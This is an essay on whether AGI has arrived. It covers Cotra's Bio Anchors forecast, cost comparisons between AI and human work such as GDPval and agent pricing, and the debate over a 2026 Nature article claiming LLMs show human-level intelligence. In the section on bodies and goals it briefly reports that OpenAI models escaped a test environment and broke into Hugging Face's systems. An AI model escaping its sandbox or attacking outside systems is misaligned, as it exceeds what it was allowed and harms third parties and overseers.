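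Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford the training. She projected how much companies would spend, how quickly computing would get cheaper, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount of computing needed. Her median date was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, considers that about 20 years too late.

The review mainly blames Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, relying mostly on one study of image recognition, and said this was the part of the model she had researched least. Later data from Epoch put the improvement at about 200% a year. Over five years, the first rate makes each unit of computing about 3.7 times as productive, while the second makes it 243 times. Later research suggested that progress is slower on easy tasks, where researchers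 have already found most of the improvements, and image recognition was an easy task by then.

In Cotra's model, the effective computing available for training, which combines hardware, spending and algorithms, grew 3.6 times a year, compared with 10.7 times in Epoch's data. A millionfold gap would take about 11 years to close at the lower rate and about six at the higher one. John Crox put Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model and got a date of 2030 for AGI. That is still a forecast, and it depends on the same growth continuing.

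Other critics objected to the anchors themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, distrusted guesses based on biology and expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such approach has appeared, and that using only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that must plan over hours or days, barely changes the result. This reply supports the forecast more than the method, because very high and very low guesses can cancel out by luck.

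The brain estimate also affects the date less than the trillion-dollar range in Grace's table suggests. If the training requirement is proportional to the brain's computing power, and effective computing grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, a tenfold error in the estimate moves the date by about one year. Going from one end of Carlsmith's range to the other, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, moves it by about four years.

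## The claim that AI systems already do human work for less than people charge

Developers sell their models' output at published prices, so a buyer can compare those prices with what people charge for the same work, without estimating the brain's computing power. This form of the claim is the easiest to test because it concerns products already on the market.

### The price of an hour's speech

People speak at about 130 words a minute, or 7,800 words an hour. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 10,400 tokens. In September 2026 Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 5.5 was $20 per million output tokens, meaning the tokens that the model writes. An hour of speech therefore costs about 21 cents:

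10,400 tokens × $20 ÷ 1,000,000 tokens = $0.208

Running the AI system for eight hours cost $1.66, less than one hour of work at George3d6's $2 wage. The buyer can also run a thousand copies for one afternoon and pay nothing the next day.

A forum post written when GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens gave an estimate about 900 times as high. Its author imagined a human-level successor that cost tens of billions of dollars to train, roughly 300 times as much as GPT-4. If the price of using the model rose by the same factor, a million tokens would cost $18,000 and an hour of speech $187. The author admitted that these assumptions were on the high side. A commenter pointed out that developers would use part of the extra computing power to train on more data rather than to build a larger model, so the cost of running the model might rise only 15-fold, which would bring the hourly figure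 down to about $9.

Opus 5.5 costs a third as much per token as GPT-4 did, which is good evidence against the assumption that a model's price rises in step with its training bill. But the $187 was for a model that could do whatever a person can, and the price of Opus 5.5 does not show that it can. Employers also usually pay people for finished work rather than for talking without stopping, and the price of a token does not show how many tokens a piece of work takes or whether the result will be any good.

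### GDPval

OpenAI built a benchmark called GDPval to compare models with professionals on finished work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output, then picked the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each sector. This gave them 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year.

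Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files such as spreadsheets or design drawings, and the work the professional produced in response. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, and a few take weeks.

Other professionals in the same occupation graded a subset of 220 tasks. They saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work. Each comparison took over an hour. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt. The grading was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader with strong feelings about AI could sometimes have let them affect the ranking.

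Claude Opus 4.1 did best in this first round, in 2025. Graders judged its work to be as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. For OpenAI's models, the figure rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. OpenAI had an interest in the result, but it probably didn't rig the test in its own favour, since a competitor's model came first. Newer models have since replaced all of these and probably do better.

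Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do each of the 220 tasks, which comes to $361 at median wages. GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper, so an attempt cost about 76 cents. This is the best single piece of evidence that AI already undercuts people, because it comes from realistic office work judged by members of the same profession. But Patwardhan and colleagues call these ratios "naive" because they leave out differences in quality and the time people spend checking the results.

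### Why cheap tokens are not cheap work

The speech calculation counts only the words a model delivers. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and suppliers charge for that text as output. If a model writes nine tokens of reasoning for each token it delivers, an hour of speech costs $2.08 instead of 21 cents.

Agents add another cost. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools such as a web browser or a file editor. At each step, the model processes the whole record of the work so far again. Suppose every step adds 1,000 tokens to the record. After 100 steps, the record is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 5.05 million tokens in total.

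Suppliers reduce this cost by storing, or caching, text that the model has already read. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), a paper that itemises the AI work that went into it, lists OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Sol as $2 per million tokens of new input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output. Reading those 5.05 million tokens would cost $10.10 without the caching discount, but costs about $1.20 with it.

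Real agents show much the same pattern. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of running agents on programming tasks. When the agents reasoned at the highest setting, only 2.5% of their tokens were output and 94.4% were cached input, yet output accounted for half of the bill. An estimate based on output alone would therefore need to be doubled, which would raise the 21 cents to about 42.

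The cost of a whole task depends heavily on the model. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that work with data, calculated costs from October 2026 list prices. A basic run cost $8.46 per task with GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with GLM. The Astra run cost about as much as 40 hours of speech from Opus 5.5. Splitting the work among several agents multiplied costs by 1.7 to 4, depending on the group of models.

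Costs are also hard to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that token use varied widely between programming problems and even between runs on the same problem. Runs that used more tokens, and therefore cost more, were no more likely to succeed.

These costs are still small compared with a professional's pay. An accountant who charges $60 an hour earns $8.46 in under nine minutes. If computing were the only expense, AI would be far cheaper in most such comparisons. But paying someone to check the AI's work often costs more than the computing.

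### The cost per accepted task

The cost per accepted task depends on three quantities. Let *a* be the cost of computing for one attempt, *r* the cost of having a person check it, and *p* the chance that the person accepts the result. Getting one acceptable result takes 1/*p* attempts on average, and the buyer pays for computing and checking each time:

cost per accepted task = (*a* + *r*) / *p*

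Suppose a person charges a firm $400 for a task. Each attempt by an AI system costs $10 in computing and $100 in checking. If the checker accepts half of the attempts, each accepted result costs $110 divided by 0.5, or $220, and the firm saves $180 by using the AI. If the checker accepts only one attempt in five, each accepted result costs $550. Hiring the person is then cheaper, even though the computing for each attempt costs one-fortieth of the person's fee.

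The AI costs less than the person only if *p* is greater than (*a* + *r*) divided by the person's fee, which is 27.5% here. Cheaper computing barely lowers this threshold. An AI that succeeded one time in five would cost $550 per accepted result, and free computing would reduce that only to $500. Halving the cost of checking instead would reduce it to $300.

Spending more on computing can save money if it makes the system more reliable. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* gives an example from a bug in Astropy, a software library for astronomers. An agent given the original description of the bug fixed it 47% of the time at a low reasoning setting, compared with 99% at higher settings. If a higher setting doubled the cost of computing from $10 to $20 per attempt, and checking each attempt still cost $100, the cost per accepted fix would fall from $234 to $121. This is compatible with the finding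 that longer runs are no more successful. A run may be long because the agent has become stuck, whereas a higher setting can make the agent more careful from the start.

### Where the formula can mislead

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. This is often wrong, because a model that lacks the knowledge a task requires will probably fail however many times it tries. Suppose a model always succeeds at half of a firm's tasks and never succeeds at the rest. Its average success rate is 50%, but retrying the failed tasks would waste money. If the firm allows one attempt at each task and then hires a person for whatever fails, it pays $110 for every task and another $400 for half of them, an average of $310 per task. This is $90 more than the formula gives, though still less than hiring a person every time.

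The formula also assumes that checking catches every failure and never rejects good work. A missed failure makes the AI look cheaper than it is, because the firm counts a bad result as finished work and discovers the cost later. The formula is least reliable for work where errors are hard to see and expensive, such as a wrong dose in a treatment plan.

The comparison can be unfair to AI as well. It assumes the person's $400 always buys a usable result, but firms check people's work too. Suppose checking the person's work also costs $100, and the checker rejects one piece in ten. By the same formula, the person costs $500 divided by 0.9, or $556 per accepted result, slightly more than the AI that fails four times in five.

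### GDPval with checking included

Patwardhan and colleagues make a similar calculation for OpenAI's models. An expert's first review of a piece of work took 109 minutes on average and cost $86. The table counts a model's work as acceptable only if it wins its comparison with the expert's. The dollar figures are approximate because they come from the averages in the paper. For comparison, an unaided expert costs $361.

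| Model | Win rate | Computing per attempt | One attempt, then an expert if it fails | Attempts until one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | $402 | $689 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | $342 | $297 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | $321 | $246 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | $307 | $222 |

GPT-4o had the lowest computing cost of the four models, over 5,000 times cheaper than the expert, but its accepted work was the most expensive, at nearly twice the cost of the expert's. A model needs a win rate of about 24% to save any money. GPT-5's win rate was well above that, but its cost advantage over the expert fell from 474-fold for computing alone to about 1.6-fold for accepted work. Its speed advantage fell from 90-fold to 1.39-fold.

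Beating a veteran's work is a demanding standard for acceptance. When OpenAI asked other experts to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the veteran's. They rated about 29% of the losing work as bad or catastrophic. A firm that accepted everything else would accept about 82% of GPT-5's work, and the cost per accepted task would fall to about $105. The result depends as much on the quality required as on the price of the model.

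The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses, or about one in 55 of all its attempts, as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. If each such error cost a firm $20,000 and reviewers missed half of them, the missed errors would add about $183 to the cost of an attempt, more than twice the cost of reviewing it. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves this cost out.

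They also leave out several things that would favour the models. They do not include review in the cost of the expert's work, and they assume that this work is always usable. They use median wages, although such experienced people usually earn more. They also expect professionals to get faster at reviewing AI work and better at telling the model what to correct.

The bigger gap is between GDPval's tasks and most people's jobs. Each request gives the model all the information it needs, whereas an employee often has to find out what the task is. When OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing some of this context, GPT-5 did worse. The benchmark also excludes work that requires talking to other people, using a company's own software or drawing heavily on unwritten knowledge. Models' win rates were highest on tasks that take a person less than two hours and fell as tasks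 became longer.

GDPval is good evidence that AI could already reduce the cost of many clearly specified office tasks in 2025. It is much weaker evidence of human-level AI at human cost, because it does little to show whether a firm could do without the employee who explains the task and checks the result.

### How fast prices are falling

Someone who accepts all this could reply that prices are falling so quickly that the remaining gap hardly matters. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the price of a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, though by then that level of ability was no longer impressive.

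A price per token can mislead if newer models use more tokens, so researchers also track the cost of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark. Using five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report written with Luke Emberson for Epoch AI, estimates that this cost has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, explain that the method involves finding the cheapest way to achieve each score at different dates.

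One example is the falling cost of answering questions from GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% in January 2025. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna got about the same score for 0.04 cents a question, roughly 725 times less.

This rate changes over time. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out that the cost of a new level of performance falls by about 66% a quarter at first, but by only 32% a quarter after two years. Over a year, the first rate makes it about 75 times cheaper, and the second less than five times cheaper. Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, so a cheap model could match an expensive one on those benchmarks and do worse at real work. And as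 Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* explains, the report's main price series follows the cost of answering a single GPQA question, which is multiple-choice, and few jobs consist of answering such questions.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score fell somewhat more slowly, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated the cost by multiplying the tokens each model used by the prices at the time. They attributed about a threefold annual improvement to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition among suppliers.

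Their evidence is weakest for SWE-bench Verified, one of their three benchmarks. This benchmark matters most for wages because it consists of real software problems and so comes closest to paid work. They had data on only 13 models and prices at the low-cost frontier, and their estimate of the annual change in price ranged from a 32-fold fall to a rise of nearly half, so prices may not have fallen at all.

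They also found that the cost of using the best available model was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends can occur together because each improvement in the best models requires more computing. If the price of computing falls tenfold but a better score takes 100 times as much computing, the new score costs ten times what the old one did. A person's job may need both older abilities, which are getting cheaper, and the newest ones, which are getting more expensive.

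### Whether completed work is getting cheaper

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the most cautious account of prices. Zhu built a price index that separates changes in price from changes in quality, like those statistical agencies use for computers. The index combines 21,024 list prices with a scale of ability based on benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token for a given level of ability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

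Zhu tracked the same models from month to month and found that their prices fell by only about 7% a year, while the average list price rose slightly. Almost all of the improvement came from new models that were more capable than their predecessors and cost about the same. Half of the total change came in two months, February and September 2025, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

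A fall of 40% a year is far slower than Epoch AI's 13-fold, but the two figures do not directly conflict. Zhu measures the price per token across the whole market, while Epoch AI finds the cheapest model that can reach a given score and counts the tokens it needs. A buyer who switches models whenever a better offer appears might come close to Epoch AI's figure, while a firm that has built its procedures around one model is more likely to get Zhu's 7%.

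Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task, which is closer to what an employer wants to know. Depending on the method and the months covered, the central estimate was an annual rise of 36%, a rise of 120% or a fall of 38%, and none of these was statistically distinguishable from zero. An August version of the paper reported a result for completed tasks, which Zhu withdrew in November because the data did not support it. The token counts all come from the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume that each model had used the same number of tokens in earlier months. These results do not show that completed work has stopped getting cheaper, and they cannot be used to test Epoch AI's estimate over the same period, because Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models behind it.

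### The hourly cost of agents

METR's time horizons don't include what an AI agent costs to run. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that cost in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), using a METR chart that shows how the length of task each model can manage grows with spending. Dividing the agent's cost for a task by the hours a person would need gives its cost per hour of human work. The chart puts a human software engineer at about $120 an hour.

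At its lowest hourly rate, every agent was cheaper than the engineer. These rates ranged from about 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. The rates rose steeply as tasks approached the limit of what each model could do. Grok 4 reached $13 an hour, and GPT-5 went from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour.

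These rates are for attempted work, and at the horizon half of the attempts fail. Counting the failures, o3 cost about $700 for each hour of successful work, excluding the cost of checking it. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition sets a limit of five times the cost of human labour, which is $600 an hour here, so o3 would be within the limit at $350 but not at $700.

Ord called this moderate evidence that the hourly cost of agents was rising along with their abilities, and warned that METR's trend might increasingly reflect what is possible rather than affordable. He also cautioned that the chart covered only a few models, and that METR appeared to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models, so their true costs could be several times lower. That would bring even o3's $350 below the engineer's pay, though perhaps not once failures are included.

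Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) mainly answers another of Ord's essays but also disputes this one. It objects that Ord compared models that were the best available at release, which misses how quickly cheaper models catch up. For example, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. After allowing for its higher price per token, the cost had fallen about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimated that costs generally fall by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, but accepted that this trend might slow and that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle.

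Ord and Epoch AI are largely describing the cost of the same ability at different stages. If o3's cost of $700 for a successful hour fell at Epoch AI's rate, it would drop below the engineer's $120 in about 9 to 13 months, a short delay by the standards of most forecasts. But by then, the best agents would be attempting longer tasks, perhaps at prices that were again higher than a wage. The wait for AI to do a particular task affordably may therefore be only a year, but the wait for it to do every task affordably lasts until the most expensive one becomes affordable.

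### When cheaper computing stops helping

Cheaper computing does little to lower the total cost when checking is the main expense. In the earlier example, a 13-fold fall in the price of computing would cut the computing cost of each attempt from $10 to 77 cents. If the checker still accepted only one attempt in five, the cost per accepted task would drop from $550 to $504, still more than the person's $400. In GDPval, making GPT-5 free would have lowered the cost of its accepted work by less than 1%.

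The long tasks in Ord's analysis, however, probably cost much more to attempt than to review. At $350 an hour, a single attempt by o3 at a 90-minute task costs $525. Cheaper computing would help a great deal with these tasks, provided that the agent succeeds often enough to be worth using.

For ordinary office work, AI has to become more reliable or easier to check. AI might do the checking itself. OpenAI trained a model to grade GDPval work, and it agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. This is close enough to suggest that AI could eventually remove part of the $86 cost of review. But a grader that matches experts on average could still miss rare catastrophic mistakes, and Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider theirs a full substitute for a person.

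## The claim that AI is already generally intelligent, whatever it costs

The calculations so far all compare what a machine costs with what a person earns. Another version of the claim is that AI is already generally intelligent, and would be just as intelligent if it cost a thousand times as much to run.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 essay for the magazine Noema, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, is an early example. They argued that the language models of the time already had the most important parts of AGI, and that people resisted this conclusion for four reasons: doubts about how to measure AGI, commitment to a rival theory of AI, belief in human exceptionalism, and concern about the economic consequences. Downes, who writes about technology and learning, thought the essay had a point but that only the first reason was a good objection. He called the other three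 straw men, though he admitted that most complaints about AI fell under one of them. Those three also explain why people object without showing that their objections are wrong.

### What general intelligence does not require

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made the fullest version of this claim in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. They argued that the language models of the day did have human-level intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin works on the theory of machine learning, and Leon Bergen is a linguist, all at the University of California San Diego.

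They start from a familiar definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, and explain how little it requires. Erika Johnson, who reported on the article for the university, writes that a generally intelligent system needs breadth, or ability in several fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, or strong performance in each. It can make mistakes, since experts do, and it can be ignorant of some fields, since everybody is. It does not have to work like a human brain or surpass people.

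Chen and colleagues also argue that a generally intelligent system doesn't have to be fast, efficient or profitable. They think industry leaders have confused these possible results of intelligence with intelligence itself. By their standard, an AI accountant that costs $2,000 an hour is as intelligent as one that does the same work for $2. Low token prices and high checking costs are therefore irrelevant to their claim.

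These exclusions rest on the principle that nobody should demand more of a machine than of a person. Chen's summary is conditional: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too." Chen and colleagues assume that people do possess it, and set aside the view that general intelligence does not exist.

Kenny Easwaran, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post about the article on the philosophy site Daily Nous, picked out this assumption as the important step. Alan Turing, the mathematician whose 1950 paper Chen and colleagues take as their starting point, precisely defined a universal computer, which can run any other computer's program. Easwaran doubted that Turing would have applied the same idea to intelligence. A universal computer is usually slower than the machine it copies, and if intelligence means responding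 well to circumstances, being slower can make it less intelligent. A driver who works out how to avoid a collision a minute after it has happened shows little intelligence about driving. So speed matters for some tasks, even if price does not.

### Three tiers of evidence

Chen and colleagues accept that no test marks a sharp boundary for general intelligence. They think it is enough to start from clear cases, such as people, who have it, and pocket calculators, which don't. They then sort the evidence into three tiers.

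The first tier consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation, which a machine would need to pass for a person in the typed exchange Turing proposed. The second consists of gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues say that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third is unnecessary for general intelligence because very few people reach it.

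The first tier is weak evidence. Johnson cites a March 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the actual humans for human. A perfect imitation of a person should do only as well as a person, so the judges were probably relying on misleading clues. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's reply in Nature, gives the older example of Eugene Goostman. This chatbot fooled some judges by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its odd answers.

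The second tier is harder to dismiss because olympiads set new problems every year, so a model can't simply repeat a solution it has seen.

### From behaviour to intelligence

The step from these results to general intelligence is an inference to the best explanation. People judge each other's understanding by conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside each other's heads, and the evidence builds up until intelligence is the most plausible explanation. Chen and colleagues argue that machines should be judged the same way.

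The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected on Daily Nous with an old thought experiment about an enormous table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation. A machine that looked up its replies in this table could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concluded that intelligence must involve more than producing the right output.

The table could never exist, because if each word of a 40-word message could be any of 100 words, there would be 10⁸⁰ possible messages, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin replied that the size is irrelevant, because the example is about what the word "intelligence" means. He is right about the meaning, but Chen and colleagues only need behaviour to be good evidence of intelligence, not identical to it. A language model is far too small to be such a table, so it must work out its answers somehow.

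Maudlin's other argument is stronger. He compared judging intelligence to judging whether a piece of fruit is real. A glance is normally enough in a grocery shop, but not for someone who knows that people have been making convincing fakes. Similarly, judging a machine's intelligence requires taking into account that its developers trained it on a vast amount of human writing. Suppose someone thinks a contestant is as likely as not to have general intelligence, and that a contestant who has it would have a 90% chance of a gold medal. If a person without it would have a 1% chance, winning the medal should make the observer 99% sure that the person has it. If a machine without it would have a 45% chance, because it was trained on almost every published problem, the same medal should make the observer only 67% sure.

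This weakens each result but does not defeat the argument. Five results of that strength would make them 97% sure if the results were independent. Many critics think they are not, because a single trick explains them all. On the "stochastic parrot" view, language models only recombine patterns from their training data and must fail at anything truly new.

"Truly new" is hard to define. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on another philosophy blog, Leiter Reports, one commenter said that models can only interpolate, or fill in the gaps between examples they have seen, but added that most human work, including most science, is interpolation too. Another replied that text can vary in so many ways that almost any new input lies outside the range of those examples, and pointed to experiments in which models picked up an unfamiliar pattern from the prompt alone.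 Bergen himself says that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Without one, neither the critics nor Chen and colleagues can establish whether the models use a single trick.

### Errors and overconfidence

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently, which researchers call hallucination. Chen and colleagues answer that these errors are becoming rarer and that people also have false memories and biases, which they assert with confidence.

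Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* supports the first half of this answer. In OpenAI's own tests, the hallucination rate was 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.2% for its successor, Astra. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, using a different measure, found a fall from 92% to 51%. The rate fell clearly on both measures, though 51% is still high.

The comparison with people is less convincing. One commenter on Daily Nous pointed out that a philosophy professor can say roughly which questions they are likely to get wrong, while a model's mistakes are unpredictable. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models tended to give confident verdicts. Recognising when you might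 be wrong matters more than the number of errors, because a colleague who knows when to ask for help needs much less checking. But this objection is about how useful the models are, since a person can have poor self-knowledge and still be generally intelligent.

### Learning from experience

Children learn a concept from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of data. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not show that the models lack general intelligence, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard is as good as one who took a year.

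That is true of chess, but the slow learner would presumably also take longer to learn the next game. If a model needs a million examples to learn what a person learns from ten, it can match the person only at tasks for which a million examples exist. Elisa Freschi, another commenter, thought the difference in data was so large that babies must recognise patterns differently from the models.

Many critics also complain that models do not go on learning from experience after training. The forum post *unsolved research problems on the road to agi* lists this among six missing abilities, along with reliability, generalisation and planning at several levels, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. For reliability, this is hard to believe, because hallucination rates have fallen. David Duffy, replying to Freschi, compared the models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome,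 who have great difficulty forming new memories. Such patients remain generally intelligent, so the comparison supports Chen and colleagues. But few of them could keep a job where the work changes every month, so it also shows how a system could satisfy the Nature definition and still not replace a worker.

Some knowledge may never reach the training data. A commenter on Leiter Reports said that models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, because they learn from written judgments, which often leave out the real reasons for a decision.

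### Bodies and goals

Some critics think intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues call this a bias in favour of humans. They argue that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that nobody thought less of the physicist Stephen Hawking's mind because he could barely move. Daniel Story objected that their own definition refers to the tasks a human can do, some of which require controlling a body. They cannot use humans as the standard and then call it bias when somebody else does. The definition includes the word "almost", but they do not say how many tasks this lets them leave out.

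Their argument about goals is less developed. They concede that models act only when a user sets them a task, but reply that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent if it always answered correctly, even if it spoke only when asked. Will Conner thought it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them adaptively, and said he would expect a student to argue the point in much more detail. The oracle example shows only that something can be intelligent without goals of its own, and Conner was asking whether it can be *generally* intelligent without them.

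The facts about autonomy have become less clear since February. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People had started the test, so the models had not acted entirely unprompted. But nobody had told them to attack an outside company, so they could evidently choose at least their own means. A definition that requires autonomy, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter, would count this as progress. For Chen and colleagues, such autonomy is irrelevant to intelligence, though it is a reason for concern about safety.

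### Uneven skills and unequal resources

A commenter on Leiter Reports thought Chen and colleagues used a low standard when it suited them. The commenter objected that they excuse a model for being worse than a physicist at physics, because nobody masters every subject, even though the model has a huge memory and far more data and energy than any person. The commenter suggested comparing the model with a human who uses the same energy and space, and likened Chen and colleagues' comparison to firing a shell from a cannon and announcing that "we achieved flight".

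This would bring cost back into the definition. Cost is a reasonable test of a design's efficiency, but a poor test of what the machine can do. A cannonball cannot fly like a bird because it cannot steer or land, and using less gunpowder would not change that.

The same discussion included an example of uneven skill. The statistician Gary Smith had asked several models to draw a possum and label parts of its body. They drew it well but put labels such as "ear" in the wrong places. Another commenter blamed the way developers had added vision to existing language models, and expected a fix within one to three years. Examples like this go out of date quickly. They also refute only the claim that AI matches people at everything, which Chen and colleagues do not make.

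### Whether the argument changes the meaning of AGI

*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the Nature article, objects mainly to the article's question. It argues that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which many people use for superintelligence and associate with characters like Commander Data from *Star Trek*. It adds that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag" of abilities, so the answer to the title's question is yes in one sense and no in another.

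According to the post, AGI became a separate term because people had begun to call all machine learning AI. This history is doubtful, since Goertzel and Legg were already using the term in the early 2000s. Chen and colleagues also say that they do not mean superintelligence. The objection is stronger as a warning that readers may take the article to claim much more than it does.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a more serious complaint, that the article weakens what AGI originally meant. They cite a 2007 definition by Legg and Marcus Hutter, who measured intelligence by how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments:

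Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the reward the agent can expect there, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. AIXI, the ideal agent mentioned in the comments on George3d6's essay, would get the highest score.

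This definition supports the critics on autonomy, because the score depends on achieving goals and not just answering questions. But it sets no pass mark, and nobody can calculate the score exactly because there is no general method for finding K. The original standard therefore cannot show that current models fall short of AGI, just as the Nature article's tiers cannot show that they have reached it.

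Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a survey in which only a minority of firms reported meaningful returns. But Chen and colleagues have already excluded profit from the definition, and firms might earn little from a generally intelligent system because it is new or unreliable, or because they have not reorganised their work around it.

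### What the executives said in September 2026

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, Brockman ended a briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", but he had been more hesitant earlier in it. Fried reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asked whether Astra might mark the arrival of AGI, he said, "I think it might be about this model." Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, relays more of Brockman's qualifications from another reporter. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

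Business Standard noted that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to AGI. According to Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, Brockman's case was that a single system could now solve hard scientific problems and also do ordinary office work, using the same software as people. Blick also observed that nobody can refute a claim about AGI as long as AGI is a feeling.

Brockman had been more specific earlier in the year. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that he described progress towards AGI as "70 to 80% there" and predicted an AGI with uneven abilities that could do almost any intellectual task people use a computer for. Astra does not easily fit that description, since it scored 41.4% at launch on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office workflows.

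Huang's post on 6 September was shorter and had fewer qualifications, stating that "AGI has arrived". It also said that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's processors and that another 400,000 were on the way, so the post also promoted his own product. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* points out that he had recently dismissed the term as effectively meaningless. Earlier in 2026 he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, meaning an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. The billion-dollar app was a standard that could be checked, but he did not apply it to Astra. Neither he nor Brockman named a test that would settle whether AGI had arrived.

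Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who co-wrote the reply to the Nature article, responded to both. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and apparently a genuine advance, but said the key question was how robust its abilities were. He expected it to do best where answers are easy to verify and to have many problems with open-ended work in the real world. Three days later he replied to Huang, saying that Huang had offered no definition and too little evidence. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, Marcus thought Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria for AGI that he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Failing those criteria is evidence against AGI only for people who accept them.

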